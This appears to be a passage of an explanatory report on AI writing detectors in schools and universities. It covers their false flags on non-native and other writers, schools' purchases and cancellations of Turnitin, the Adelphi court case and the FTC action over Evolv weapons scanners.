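| Human essays wrongly flagged | English learners | Other pupils |
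|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| RADAR | 37% | 35% |
| E5-small | 80% | 76% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% |

Desklib had almost no gap in the Pindrop test but a gap of eight percentage points here, although both teams drew on the same collection of American school essays. The most likely reason is that Stowe and colleagues tuned each detector's cut-off on 1,000 sample texts, while Basu and colleagues used the default settings, as an ordinary customer would. The two teams may also have used different versions of Desklib. A detector can therefore be fair at one cut-off and unfair at another, so a seller's evidence of fairness applies only to the cut-off the seller tested.

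The error rates for all pupils in this table are also far too high for a school to accept, whatever the gap. *BAID* reports even higher error rates for dialects. Desklib wrongly flagged 74% of messages in Singlish, the English of Singapore, and 80% of tweets in African American English. But it also wrongly flagged 65% of the texts in standard American English, so most of the errors probably occurred because the texts were very short.

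### What happens when an editor corrects the English

If learners' English causes the false flags, having a native speaker correct it should remove them. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) could check this in *Style as a Confound* because they obtained 135,389 documents that non-native writers sent to an English editing company between 2018 and 2025, along with the versions that human editors returned. More than half were academic papers and over a third were admissions documents. Each pair had the same author and content, so only the language differed. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company, which has an interest in whether its customers get flagged.

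They ran both versions through 13 public research detectors. On the originals from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered the share of documents flagged by some detectors and raised it for others. Over the whole period, the share fell from 19% to 9% for one trained classifier and from 76% to 71% for RADAR. It rose from 25% to 30% for Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on a language model's probabilities, and from 20% to 26% for LastDE+, a similar tool. Heavier editing generally produced larger shifts in the same direction, but for six of the 13 detectors the shifts were too small to matter in practice.

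The extreme rates are a poor guide to how the detectors would perform in normal use. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5, a cut-off that works much better for some detectors than for others. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reports that, on a standard set of human texts, GLTR wrongly flags 99.3% at a cut-off of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. The 99.9% that Park and colleagues measured for GLTR is therefore mostly a result of their cut-off. The changes they found between the original and edited versions are more reliable, because they applied the same rule to both.

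Those changes complicate Liang's explanation. Editing by native speakers slightly raised the scores of all four detectors that measure only how predictable the words are. In the 2023 experiment, using ChatGPT to make learners' essays sound more native had the opposite effect. But ChatGPT supplied richer vocabulary, which is harder to predict, while the editors mostly corrected mistakes and replaced odd phrases with standard ones, which are easier to predict. Common words can make a learner's prose predictable even when mistakes make parts of it hard to predict.

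Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, found the same thing on a smaller scale. Correcting only the grammar of non-native essays raised a detector's 0-to-1 estimate of AI authorship by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the effect on writing that was already fluent. Having an essay proofread therefore makes a student more likely to be flagged by some detectors and less likely to be flagged by others.

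Park and colleagues had no documents by native speakers, so they could not measure a gap between native and non-native writers. But their results show that some methods rarely flag non-native prose. Four of the 13 detectors flagged fewer than 2% of the originals even at the crude cut-off, and Binoculars flagged 0.1%.

### The writer or the writing conditions

Another explanation for the 2023 result is that the detectors reacted to the conditions people wrote under. A strict assignment, a time limit or a template narrows the choice of words and makes essays resemble each other, whoever writes them. If the learners in a study wrote for an exam and the native speakers did not, the study will show a gap between the groups even if being a non-native speaker has no effect.

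*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) used 1,882 Russian documents to test whether the conditions in which a text is produced can alone change its score. The main comparison used texts that the same language model had written on the same subject, from instructions that differed only in wording. Kirichenko scored them with four methods: a hand-built index of features, a trained classifier, a measure based on an open language model, and another AI model acting as judge. The change of wording lowered the scores on the first three methods and raised them on the fourth, and none of these shifts was plausibly due to chance.

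Machines wrote every text in that comparison, so we can't use it to work out how much of the gap between human learners and native speakers comes from their assignments. But it does show that scores can change measurably when authorship stays the same. Kirichenko also found that the source of a text was enough by itself to separate the human documents from the machine ones almost perfectly. Liang's study had a similar weakness, because all the learners' essays came from one website and all the others from a single American collection.

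Stowe's sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. All the writers were American pupils writing persuasive essays, but one of the three collections, with 6,482 essays, contained only English learners. Some of the apparent effect of being a learner could therefore come from that collection's assignments. The *BAID* comparison is less affected by this problem because its learners and other pupils came from the same collection.

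A better test would have learners and native speakers answer the same questions under similar conditions. Li and Wan had such material in 5,138 essays by 2,569 people on two set topics, taken from a collection of Asian learners' English that also includes some native speakers. Binoculars was more accurate for learners (about 95%) than for native speakers (90%). This is weak evidence against Liang's result, because the accuracy figures show little about false accusations. They combine the human essays with 61,656 AI essays written to imitate each kind of author. More than nine-tenths of the texts were AI-written, so the figures mostly reflect how many AI essays the detector caught. Also, only 73 of the human writers were native speakers.

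Autistic writers also report false accusations, but the predictability of their prose doesn't seem to be the reason. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* compares about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autistic forums and 1.5% of the others. When the researchers cut every post to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference was statistically significant, but perplexity was no lower in the posts from autistic forums.

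This is a small effect in one outdated detector, and the forum where someone posts only roughly indicates whether they are autistic. The overall rate is more surprising. Park and colleagues found that a version of the same OpenAI detector, also at a cut-off of 0.5, flagged 93% of documents that non-native writers produced before ChatGPT. On the standard set of human texts that Li and Wan cite, the rate was 6.6%. Either this detector often misclassifies formal documents or the teams interpreted its output differently. Either way, the kind of text or the set-up of the test made a far larger difference than the kind of person.

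The university needs to know whether the student's English or the assignment caused a false flag, even though the distinction makes no difference to a student who is wrongly accused. If rigid assignments cause the false flags, native speakers writing formulaic laboratory reports are also at risk, and a test on learners' essays alone would not reveal this.

### Is the bias impossible to remove?

Smirnov argues that a detector can't stop flagging fluent, formal human prose without losing its ability to catch text from AI models it wasn't trained on. Smirnov divides a trained detector's score into two parts. One part reflects how typical a text is, meaning how well a language model could have predicted it, and comes from the language model underlying the detector. The other part comes from training on examples of human and AI text.

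When Smirnov tested each part on text from unfamiliar AI models, the inherited part ranked AI text above human text 72% to 86% of the time. The trained part did so only 55% to 60% of the time, which is little better than guessing. So a detector works on new models mainly by measuring typicality. Polished human prose is also highly typical, which causes the false flags.

Suppose a detector flags every text whose typicality score is at or above a cut-off. Once a buyer decides what share of AI text to catch, that sets the cut-off, which in turn sets the share of formal human text wrongly flagged. Adjusting the scores afterwards without changing the order of the texts can't improve this trade-off, because each cut-off on the new scale flags the same texts as some cut-off on the old one. A detector can avoid the trade-off only by using information other than typicality, and in Smirnov's experiments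 that information did not carry over to new models.

In those experiments, one detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from sources outside its training data to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar AI models. Smirnov then tried six types of fix, such as erasing typicality from the detector's internal calculations or penalising the detector during training for relying on it. None solved the problem of false flags, and some also made the detector worse at catching text from new models.

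The proof assumes that a detector's treatment of human text depends only on this one quantity. Smirnov gives evidence that this holds for particular research detectors, but a company with more data might find other signals that do carry over. Detectors such as Binoculars, which compare a text's predictability with what would be normal for such a text, didn't flag formal writers more than informal ones. But in one comparison, Binoculars caught only 16% of text from unfamiliar models, while a trained system caught 97%.

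Pangram's results partly fit the trade-off. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, it flagged almost no human abstracts, which are very formal, and it missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. But it caught nearly all of GPT-5's rewrites, so its compromise is at least much better than the one Smirnov measured.

Even if the argument is right, it applies to fluent native writers of formal prose, whom it says no one can protect, and not to non-native writers. Essays from an English exam for learners were easy to tell from AI text, and detectors ranked the AI text higher 95% to 99% of the time. Two of the three types of detector could keep false flags on these essays to 13% or less while still catching text from unfamiliar models. That rate would be unacceptable in a school, but it is far below the 69% for formal writing. On this evidence, developers can reduce the bias against non-native writers that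 Liang found, but protecting formal writers is harder.

An AI company can watermark its model's text by building a hidden statistical pattern into the words the model chooses, which a checker then looks for. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that this test avoids the bias against non-native writers, because the chance of a false match doesn't depend on how a person writes. However, it can only find text from models whose makers have added a watermark.

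### Which detectors show the bias

The detectors of early 2023 showed a severe bias on the TOEFL essays, though it is unclear how much of it came from language and how much from exam conditions. Among the open research tools, Ghostbuster, ZipPy and one version of DeTeCtive still gave learners markedly higher scores in the Pindrop test. Desklib's gap was negligible in one study and eight points in another. RADAR's gap was close to zero in both, but it wrongly flags so many people of every background that the small gap is not a reason to use it. Binoculars has the best independent record, with a one-point gap on school essays and almost no flags on the editing company's documents.

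Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram have each reported little or no bias in their current or recent products. Stowe, Park and Basu and their colleagues all left these companies' products out of their studies, so the products have had little independent testing on learners' essays.

Some indirect independent evidence suggests that Pangram rarely flags non-native writers wrongly. If second-language writers wrote even a fifth of the 5,000 abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's sample, Pangram wrongly flagged at most one of about 1,000, which would put its false positive rate for them below roughly 0.5%. But published scientists are experienced writers, and many have had help with their English, so the result may be different for a first-year student writing alone in a second language.

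## What do schools ask before they buy a detector, and why do some cancel?

Schools that buy detectors mostly talk about price, demand from teachers and how well the product works with their existing software. Few report testing a detector's accuracy themselves. Some that later cancelled blamed false accusations, but in 2026 several universities left Turnitin over what the company might do with students' essays.

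### From free feature to paid upgrade

Many universities got Turnitin's AI detector without deciding to adopt it. They already paid for the company's plagiarism checker, which compares an essay with a database of existing texts, and Turnitin added the detector to it. Alvarado (2024) told staff at San Francisco State University, in *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability*, that Turnitin switched the detector on for all customers in 2023 as a beta test, at no extra cost.

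A university that didn't want the detector had to ask Turnitin to withhold it. In Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool*, the director of the academic integrity programme explains why the university did so. Staff could not see how Turnitin arrived at its scores, whereas a plagiarism report lets a teacher compare the matching passages side by side. Instructors also couldn't turn the score off, and Turnitin, rather than the university, set the launch timetable. None of these objections depends on an error rate, because Colorado State wanted to be able to check and control the tool before it affected misconduct cases.

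The free period ended on June 1, 2024. While negotiating a new contract with the California State University system (Cal State), which includes San Francisco State, Turnitin announced that the detector would become a paid extra. San Francisco State then lost the feature. In the notice, Alvarado attributes the loss to the charge and doesn't mention accuracy. The University of Limerick in Ireland faced the same choice in March 2024 and declined for a different reason. Its *Turnitin* page cites national guidance on the limitations of AI detectors.

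Teachers had been using the detector for about a year when their universities had to decide whether to pay for it. That gave them time to get used to it, but it didn't test the detector's accuracy, because teachers usually can't find out whether a flag is right.

### What Cal State paid

The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism* draws on purchasing records that reporters obtained from about 60 institutions in California and from the City University of New York (CUNY). The records list the detector's price separately from the plagiarism checker's, which makes Cal State's purchase unusually easy to follow.

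The system signed a contract in March 2024. Each campus could take the plagiarism checker alone or pay more for a version that included the AI detector.

| Price per student | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism checker only | $2.59 | $2.71 |
| With AI detector, original offer | $3.05 | $3.19 |
| With AI detector, after system-wide discount | | $3.12 |

In the second year, the detector therefore added 48 cents per student, or about 18%, to the original price, and only six campuses accepted. A campus with 20,000 students would have paid $9,600 more.

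Leslie Kennedy, who oversees academic technology at the chancellor's office, then told Turnitin that other campuses wanted the detector but couldn't afford it. Turnitin offered a further 13% off if Cal State bought for the whole system. The discount probably applied only to the detector supplement, since the total price fell by just 7 cents, or about 2%. Kennedy contributed about $100,200 from the chancellor's budget, and 16 more campuses gained access.

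Most of those 16 campuses had presumably turned down the original offer, and then the price and who paid changed. Their participation therefore doesn't show that 16 separate buyers examined the detector and judged it worth the money. The Markup's account of the deal covers demand, discounts and the number of campuses, but mentions no accuracy guarantee, trial on students' essays or refund if the detector performed badly. The contract could still contain such terms, since an article about prices might leave them out, but nothing in Kennedy's description of the negotiation suggests that they played a part.

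Buyers can also learn little about quality from the price, because Turnitin charged very different amounts for the same product. In 2021–22, before the detector existed, CUNY paid $1.79 per student for the plagiarism checker, the University of California, Berkeley paid $2.11, and a continuing-education division at the University of California, Irvine paid $6.50. More recently, a community college district in Orange County paid $3.57 for the package that includes the AI detector, while Cal State paid $3.12. Michel Davidoff, who used to negotiate technology purchases for Cal State, told The Markup that a university's size and reputation routinely affect what it pays. Small colleges get the worst deals and are also the least able to run their own tests.

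### How school districts explain the purchase

Broward County Public Schools in Florida, which has more than 230,000 students, is paying Turnitin over $550,000 for a three-year contract, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*. That is about 80 cents per student per year if the contract covers every student.

Sherri Wilson, the district's director of innovative learning, told NPR that Broward was "totally aware" of research showing that the detector isn't always right. She said the district has it mainly because it saves teachers time by scanning work quickly and helps them start conversations with students about their writing. Broward also offers the International Baccalaureate and Cambridge programmes, which require teachers to confirm that work is a student's own before sending it to outside examiners.

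The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because both programmes told NPR that schools don't have to use a detector to meet the requirement. Broward replied that it had chosen Turnitin as one way to do so.

The other two reasons, better decisions and less work, depend on accuracy, but an accuracy test alone couldn't confirm them. Each wrong flag takes up a teacher's time, and a conversation based on a false suspicion may do harm even if no punishment follows. Broward could compare how long teachers spend on suspected cases with and without the software, but it gave NPR no such figures.

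Shaker Heights, a district of about 4,400 students near Cleveland, made a smaller purchase, paying GPTZero about $5,600 a year for licences for 27 teachers, or roughly $207 each. One of them, John Grady, told NPR that he runs every essay through the detector and looks further if the score is above 50%. He then checks the document's revision history to see how long the student worked on it and how many edits they made. If the student made few edits and spent hardly any time, he asks them why the detector flagged the essay. He estimates that about 75% of these students admit to using AI, and he lets them rewrite the work for less credit.

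This is closer to a test in real use than anything Broward offered, but it measures Grady's whole procedure. Students reach the conversation only if their revision history also looks suspicious, so the 75% is not the share of GPTZero's flags that are correct. The figure is also one teacher's recollection. Some of the other 25% may have lied, and a few innocent students may have confessed because a rewrite for reduced credit seemed easier than arguing. Still, the procedure gives honest students a chance to clear themselves before Grady accuses them.

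### Teachers whose districts don't pay

Teachers might still use AI detectors when their district refuses to buy one. In September 2025, a teacher in Prince George's County, Maryland, sent a 17-year-old student, Ailsa Ostovitz, a screenshot from a detection program. The program estimated a 30.76% probability that she had used AI in an assignment about the music she listens to. She denied it and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher didn't respond and lowered her grade.

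The district told NPR that it doesn't pay for AI detection software and advises teachers not to rely on it. Ostovitz's teacher had found a tool independently. Its score, a 31% probability of AI use, was poor evidence because it would ordinarily mean a 69% probability that Ostovitz hadn't used AI. Edward Tian, GPTZero's co-founder, says that on his company's scale a score under 50% means that a person more likely wrote the text. NPR doesn't name the program the teacher used, and its scale may differ.

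After meeting Ostovitz's mother in November, the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI. Although nobody in the district had bought a detector, Ostovitz now checks all her homework with several and rewrites any sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

One argument for buying a detector is that a school can then choose a single good one, train teachers to interpret its results and control where students' work goes. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania made part of this argument when it announced that it would keep Turnitin's detector. Its *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) lists as one benefit that staff would upload less student work to "unvetted sites".

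National surveys suggest that AI detectors are widely used in schools. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, surveyed 806 American teachers of grades 6 to 12 about the 2024–25 school year. Of these teachers, 43% regularly used an AI detector, 27% had experimented with one and 29% had never used one. In the group's previous survey, 39% were regular users, as K-12 Dive also reported, and 39% had never used one. If the two samples were about the same size, the rise in regular use could be due to chance, but the fall in the share who had never used a detector is too large for that.

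The same survey helps explain the demand. Seventy-one percent of the teachers said that students' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether a student's work was their own. Twenty-four percent said that a company had automatically added AI to an educational tool they already used. That figure includes all kinds of AI, but it suggests that the way Turnitin introduced its detector was not unusual.

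Schools have been slower to provide rules. K-12 Dive reported that two-thirds of teachers in the earlier survey had no guidance on what to do when they suspected a student. One in five students said that they or someone they knew had faced an accusation of AI cheating that lacked proof or later turned out to be wrong. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* found that only 18% of 2,069 public-school teachers surveyed in February and March 2026 had any formal guidance from administrators on using AI tools. That survey asked about AI in teachers' work generally, so it can't show whether detector use has grown since 2025.

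### Washington State University cancels

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the plagiarism checker. Its vice provost, Bill Davis, explained why in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), which began with the risk of wrongly flagging students. The university ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in the autumn of 2024. Assuming a false positive rate of 1%, Davis concluded that the detector had probably flagged about 1,485 of them in error.

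That calculation applies the 1% error rate to every assessment, but the rate covers only those written by people. If AI had written a fifth of them, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,188 of the remaining 118,838. The result also depends on the error rate itself. Davis attributed a rate of 1–2% to Turnitin, citing a guide from another university's law library, but Turnitin's own figure is under 1%.

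| Wrong flags among 148,547 assessments | 0.5% false positive rate | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote none | 743 | 1,485 | 2,971 |
| AI wrote 20% | 594 | 1,188 | 2,377 |
| AI wrote 50% | 371 | 743 | 1,485 |

So 1,485 is the highest possible number at an error rate of 1%, but Davis presented it as the likely one. Some of the assessments may have been too short for Turnitin to score, which would lower the number further. But a few hundred wrong flags in one semester could still be too many. To judge that, the university would need to know how many assessments Turnitin flagged in all and how many of those flags led an instructor to accuse someone, and the memo includes neither number.

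Davis had better evidence from its own hearings. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of its academic integrity cases about AI ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted a detector's result without other evidence. This shows that many instructors treated a score as proof, even though university policy required other evidence. The figure is not a false positive rate, because the finding means only that the case was too weak, and some of those students may have used AI.

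Davis also reported growing distress and anger among accused students, and objected that students couldn't see the detector's report, though instructors could. Students therefore couldn't raise a problem before their instructor did. But if students had been able to see the score, anyone who had used AI could have kept editing until it fell.

The Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* reproduces a forum post in which faculty members objected to the cancellation. They complained that it came without warning in the middle of a semester, and argued that much of Davis's case for cancelling rested on something the rules already prohibited. Some instructors had used a flag only as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing, and they no longer had that prompt. The faculty members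 also asked how the university had measured students' distress and whether the students' complaints were representative.

The objection about misuse is strong. The university could have refused to hear any case that rested on a detector alone and left the tool with instructors who used it carefully. But the students in those cases would still have been accused, and instructors might have kept ignoring the rule, as so many already had. The complaint about workload is harder to answer. Faculty pointed out that the university was buying more AI products and encouraging people to use them while removing a way to detect misuse.

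Removing the detector also leaves instructors to rely more on their own suspicions. Davis cited a study in which people who regularly use AI could have false positive rates of 4% or more when identifying AI text, and noted that this was higher than Turnitin's rate. Davis reasonably concluded that suspicion isn't enough to find a student responsible, but this means that cancelling the software won't by itself reduce false accusations.

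In its response, the Faculty Senate attributed the timing to the subscription's renewal, which gave the university a chance to drop the detector and keep the rest. Davis had also told the Senate that most similar universities did not use such programs because of false positives and the complaints that followed. The memo named six, including Colorado State, whose original reasons in 2023 were about transparency, control and timing. A list of universities without a detector can therefore suggest more agreement about accuracy than there is.

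### A false accusation in court

Two weeks before the Washington State memo, a New York court ruled on a case that began with a Turnitin score. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, worked on a history essay with a university tutor and submitted it in November 2024. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated, and the professor gave it a zero and reported him. Adelphi found him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

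Newby sued, and Adelphi argued that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool", as Newsday reported. It said the professor had also relied on experience and on the essay's content and voice. Newby's family spent six figures on legal costs because a second finding against him could have led to expulsion.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. In cases like this, a New York court reviews whether the university had a rational basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules. It doesn't decide again whether the student cheated. After the initial decision, the professor had emailed Newby, encouraging him to contest it and expressing surprise that the system had treated him as responsible by default. Marber held that this email undermined the accusation. Marber also found that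 Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and that the official who made the decision had then ruled on the appeal.

Marber criticised Adelphi for not considering results Newby had submitted from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which both indicated that the essay was human-written. She decided that the university had reached its finding improperly. She didn't decide which detector was right, and the opinion contains no finding about Turnitin's accuracy. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* nevertheless reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI.

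Adelphi's decision would still have failed with a more accurate detector, given the email and the appeal process. A buyer's legal risk comes largely from what staff do after the detector flags a student's work. The case may worry universities, but Davis did not mention it in the memo, and none of the other universities that cancelled in 2026 cited it in the announcements described here.

### Universities that left over accuracy

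The University of Waterloo in Canada is the clearest example of a university that cancelled because it doubted the detector worked. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites published studies of unreliability and of bias against students whose first language isn't English. The university had also run its own tests, in which Turnitin more than once scored human writing as 100% AI-generated. It concluded that the benefits did not justify the price, which it had to pay in US dollars.

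Most purchases lack the kind of evidence that a buyer's own test provides. But the University of Waterloo didn't report how many essays it tested, so its error rate is unknown. Two errors in 50 essays would be alarming, while two in 1,000 would be a lower rate than Turnitin claims. The university also went too far in concluding that no product on the market could effectively identify AI text. That conclusion relied partly on outdated 2023 tests by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, and by September 2025 some commercial detectors were performing well on text written entirely by AI.

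*SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reported that several South African universities made similar decisions. The University of Cape Town disabled its detector in October 2025, Stellenbosch University dropped Turnitin's at the end of that year, and the University of the Free State announced that it would stop using its detector on July 1, 2026. All three cited doubts about reliability and turned to redesigned assessments, such as supervised exams and oral presentations. The University of the Witwatersrand never adopted a detector.

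North-West University kept its detector. It told Mashabane that the tool's accuracy of over 98% and false positive rate below 1% made it a useful first indicator, provided that lecturers checked for themselves. Washington State had converted about the same error rate into a count of 1,485 wrong flags.

### What happens to students' essays

In the summer of 2026, Turnitin gave its customers a reason to leave that was unrelated to false positives. It planned to change the licence students accept when they submit work, starting July 14, so that it could use submissions to improve or develop AI tools. The University of Sussex told staff in *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes* (Piatt, 2026) that Turnitin had paused the change after sector bodies objected. On July 23, the university told them there would be no change during the 2026–27 academic year.

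Turnitin has since ruled out any change before September 1, 2027, according to Carrillo (2026) in *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash*. The company denies that it uses or plans to use student submissions to train generative AI (models that write text). But it has kept the option of using essays, with names removed, to refine its detector and marking software, which are also AI models.

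Dickinson (2026), a students' union officer at the University of York, argues in *A supplier shouldn't be able to rewrite who owns students' essays* that this reassurance is narrower than it looks. Dickinson points out that the proposed licence covered AI tools in general, while the denial covers only generative ones, and that having "no plans" is not a contractual promise. Removing names protects students' privacy but doesn't settle who may copy their work. Students also have no real chance to refuse when a course requires them to submit through Turnitin.

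Dickinson also notes that the current licence already gives Turnitin permanent, irrevocable rights to use students' work, including to improve its services generally. If so, postponing the new wording protects students less than universities might hope, and universities had already been accepting much of the risk for years.

Turnitin's position has some merit, because training and testing a detector on real coursework could reduce its mistakes on such work, especially if the data includes submissions from before ChatGPT. A university could reasonably want a better detector and still refuse to let its students' work be used to develop one without their consent.

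Arcadia University piloted the detector in spring 2026, with 13 workshops that it says evaluated the tool's impact and accuracy. After the pilot, it announced that it would renew for 2026–27, but it published no accuracy figures with the announcement. The university's lawyers then advised against renewal because of the new licence terms, and the service stopped in June. Arcadia still uses Turnitin's plagiarism checker.

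The University of Southampton went further and decided to leave Turnitin altogether. *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported the decision in August, after Turnitin had postponed the change. The university's *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin* (2026) explained that Turnitin still intended to revisit the matter the following year. The university will let the contract expire after 2026–27, and it told courses that began on or after September 14, 2026 not to use Turnitin for assignments.

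University College London (UCL) followed in November. During 2026–27, it will phase out Feedback Studio, the Turnitin product that students use to submit work and staff use to mark it. Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) attributes this to the proposed licence as well.

Leaving is easier for a university that already has a substitute. Southampton's learning platform, Blackboard, includes a plagiarism checker called SafeAssign, so departments could switch without a new purchase. According to Dickinson, the university told them to stop using Turnitin and did not pay to end the contract early. Aberystwyth University had also lobbied against the licence change, but its contract runs until July 2027 and it is still deciding whether Blackboard would be an adequate replacement.

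The University of Westminster plans to retire Feedback Studio in July 2027, partly because running Turnitin alongside Blackboard confuses students, and Blackboard already handles about a third of submissions. The university also says that plagiarism checkers can't match AI-written text to a source, and that AI detectors risk false positives, particularly for non-native speakers of English. Running two systems would probably have been a problem even with a perfect detector.

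### Which facts changed buyers' minds

| University | What it gave up | When | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco State | AI detector | June 2024 | End of the free trial |
| Waterloo | AI detector | September 2025 | Unreliability, bias and cost |
| Cape Town | AI detector | October 2025 | Unreliability |
| Washington State | AI detector | February 2026 | False positives and students' complaints |
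| Arcadia | AI detector | June 2026 | Licence terms |
| Southampton | All Turnitin products | From September 2026 | Use of students' work |
| UCL | Feedback Studio | During 2026–27 | Use of students' work |
| Westminster | Feedback Studio | By July 2027 | Duplicate systems, among others |

Turnitin's advertised error rate can't explain when these universities left, because it has stayed close to 1% since the launch in 2023. By 2026, Washington State had a record of failed misconduct cases and angry students. Waterloo had seen the detector misjudge human writing in its own tests. San Francisco State faced a new fee, while Arcadia, Southampton and UCL faced new contract terms. Renewal dates also helped determine when a university could act.

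A licence clause may have prompted universities to act faster than error rates did because their lawyers could reach a firm view on it without running an experiment. It also applied to every student who submitted work, whereas false positives affect a minority, who then have to prove they are innocent. This is an inference from a small number of cases. Universities choose which reasons to publish, and protecting students' work sounds better in an announcement than saving money. Those that renew rarely explain why, so the table can't show how common cancellation is or whether the universities that renewed had better evidence.

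Accuracy mattered to several of these buyers, but few said what level would be good enough. Nicole De Wet-Billings, who directs academic affairs at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Mashabane that the university would reconsider if sufficiently accurate tools became available. Without a figure for "sufficiently", neither a seller nor an independent tester could show that a detector was accurate enough.

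## Do AI weapons detectors in schools show the same pattern?

AI weapons detectors in schools largely show the same pattern. School districts have spent millions of dollars on them with little published evidence that they work, and few cancelled their contracts when a regulator challenged the best-known seller's claims. But schools learn more about false alarms than they do with text detectors, because a guard who opens a bag finds out within a minute whether the alarm was right. They still rarely find out how many weapons the scanners miss.

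### What Evolv sells

The best-documented product is Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner from the American company Evolv. Visitors walk past pillars that hold low-frequency radio sensors, and software checks whether they are carrying a gun, a knife or a bomb. Its developers trained the software on roughly 50,000 scans, according to *Scanner Sees Guns, Misses Knives*.

Evolv's selling point was that people could keep walking with their bags on and their pockets full. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, objected to Evolv's claims that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. The company later toned down its slogans. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, found that "weapons-free zones" in September 2022 had become "safe zones" two months later and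 "safer zones" by November 2023.

In its complaint, the FTC argued that Express differs from a metal detector only in its marketing, because it senses nothing but metal. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since two machines that both sense metal can differ greatly in how well they tell a gun from a laptop. Testing would have to show whether Express does this well enough to justify its price, which the digital-rights group EFF puts at five times that of a traditional metal detector.

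### The knife in Utica

In March 2022, the school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools. That October, a student carried a seven-inch knife past the scanner at Proctor High School and stabbed another student. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to the FTC's complaint as reported in KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*.

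Brian Nolan, the district's superintendent, told the BBC that staff had since found three more knives on students who said they had walked straight through the scanners, Gizmodo reported. The district replaced Proctor's scanners with metal detectors but at first kept the scanners in its other 12 schools.

Raising the sensitivity is like loosening a text detector's cut-off, because the scanner catches more knives but also stops more students with binders. The table shows possible results for 10,000 scans if ten people are carrying knives. The lower setting's 58% detection rate comes from a stadium test described below, and its 25% false alarm rate follows from the statement that Utica's rate "doubled to 50%". The 90% detection rate at the higher setting is an assumption.

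| Setting | Knives found | Knives missed | People stopped for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (finds 58%, 25% false alarms) | 6 | 4 | about 2,500 |
| Higher (finds 90%, 50% false alarms) | 9 | 1 | about 5,000 |

Each additional knife found requires roughly 800 more searches. A district might accept that to prevent a stabbing, but it would have to pay people to do the searches, and Evolv had promised savings on staff. Guards who find nothing hundreds of times in a row may also search less carefully. In Pittsburgh, a scanner flagged a student's gun in November 2024, but the school failed to confiscate it.

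Records from Dorchester County, Maryland, suggest that the table's lower setting is realistic. Over seven months, Evolv scanners there raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans, or about 23%, and staff confirmed 123 weapons, so about one alert in 270 led to a confirmed weapon. Cera and Koppelman obtained these figures through a public records request and published them in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. Their article is broadly favourable to Evolv, and their publisher's investment fund held shares in the company, which makes the unflattering alert count more believable.

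Most of the false alarms come from things students carry every day. Evolv concedes in a July 2026 sales brief that packed bags with laptops and umbrellas can trigger more alerts. Granite School District in Utah makes students put their Chromebooks on a conveyor. The district told KSL that it pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff to run the scanners, so the staff cost more than three times as much per year as the machines.

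### The FTC's case

In November 2024, when more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, the FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to file the complaint. They also approved a settlement, which a federal judge signed on December 5. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the settlement's terms, which forbid the company to make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results without competent and reliable evidence. Evolv may still make any claim it can support, although EFF described the terms as banning all claims on these subjects.

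*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint's allegation that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. At settings that could reliably detect them, the false positive rate allegedly rose as high as 50%, which removed much of the promised advantage over ordinary metal detectors.

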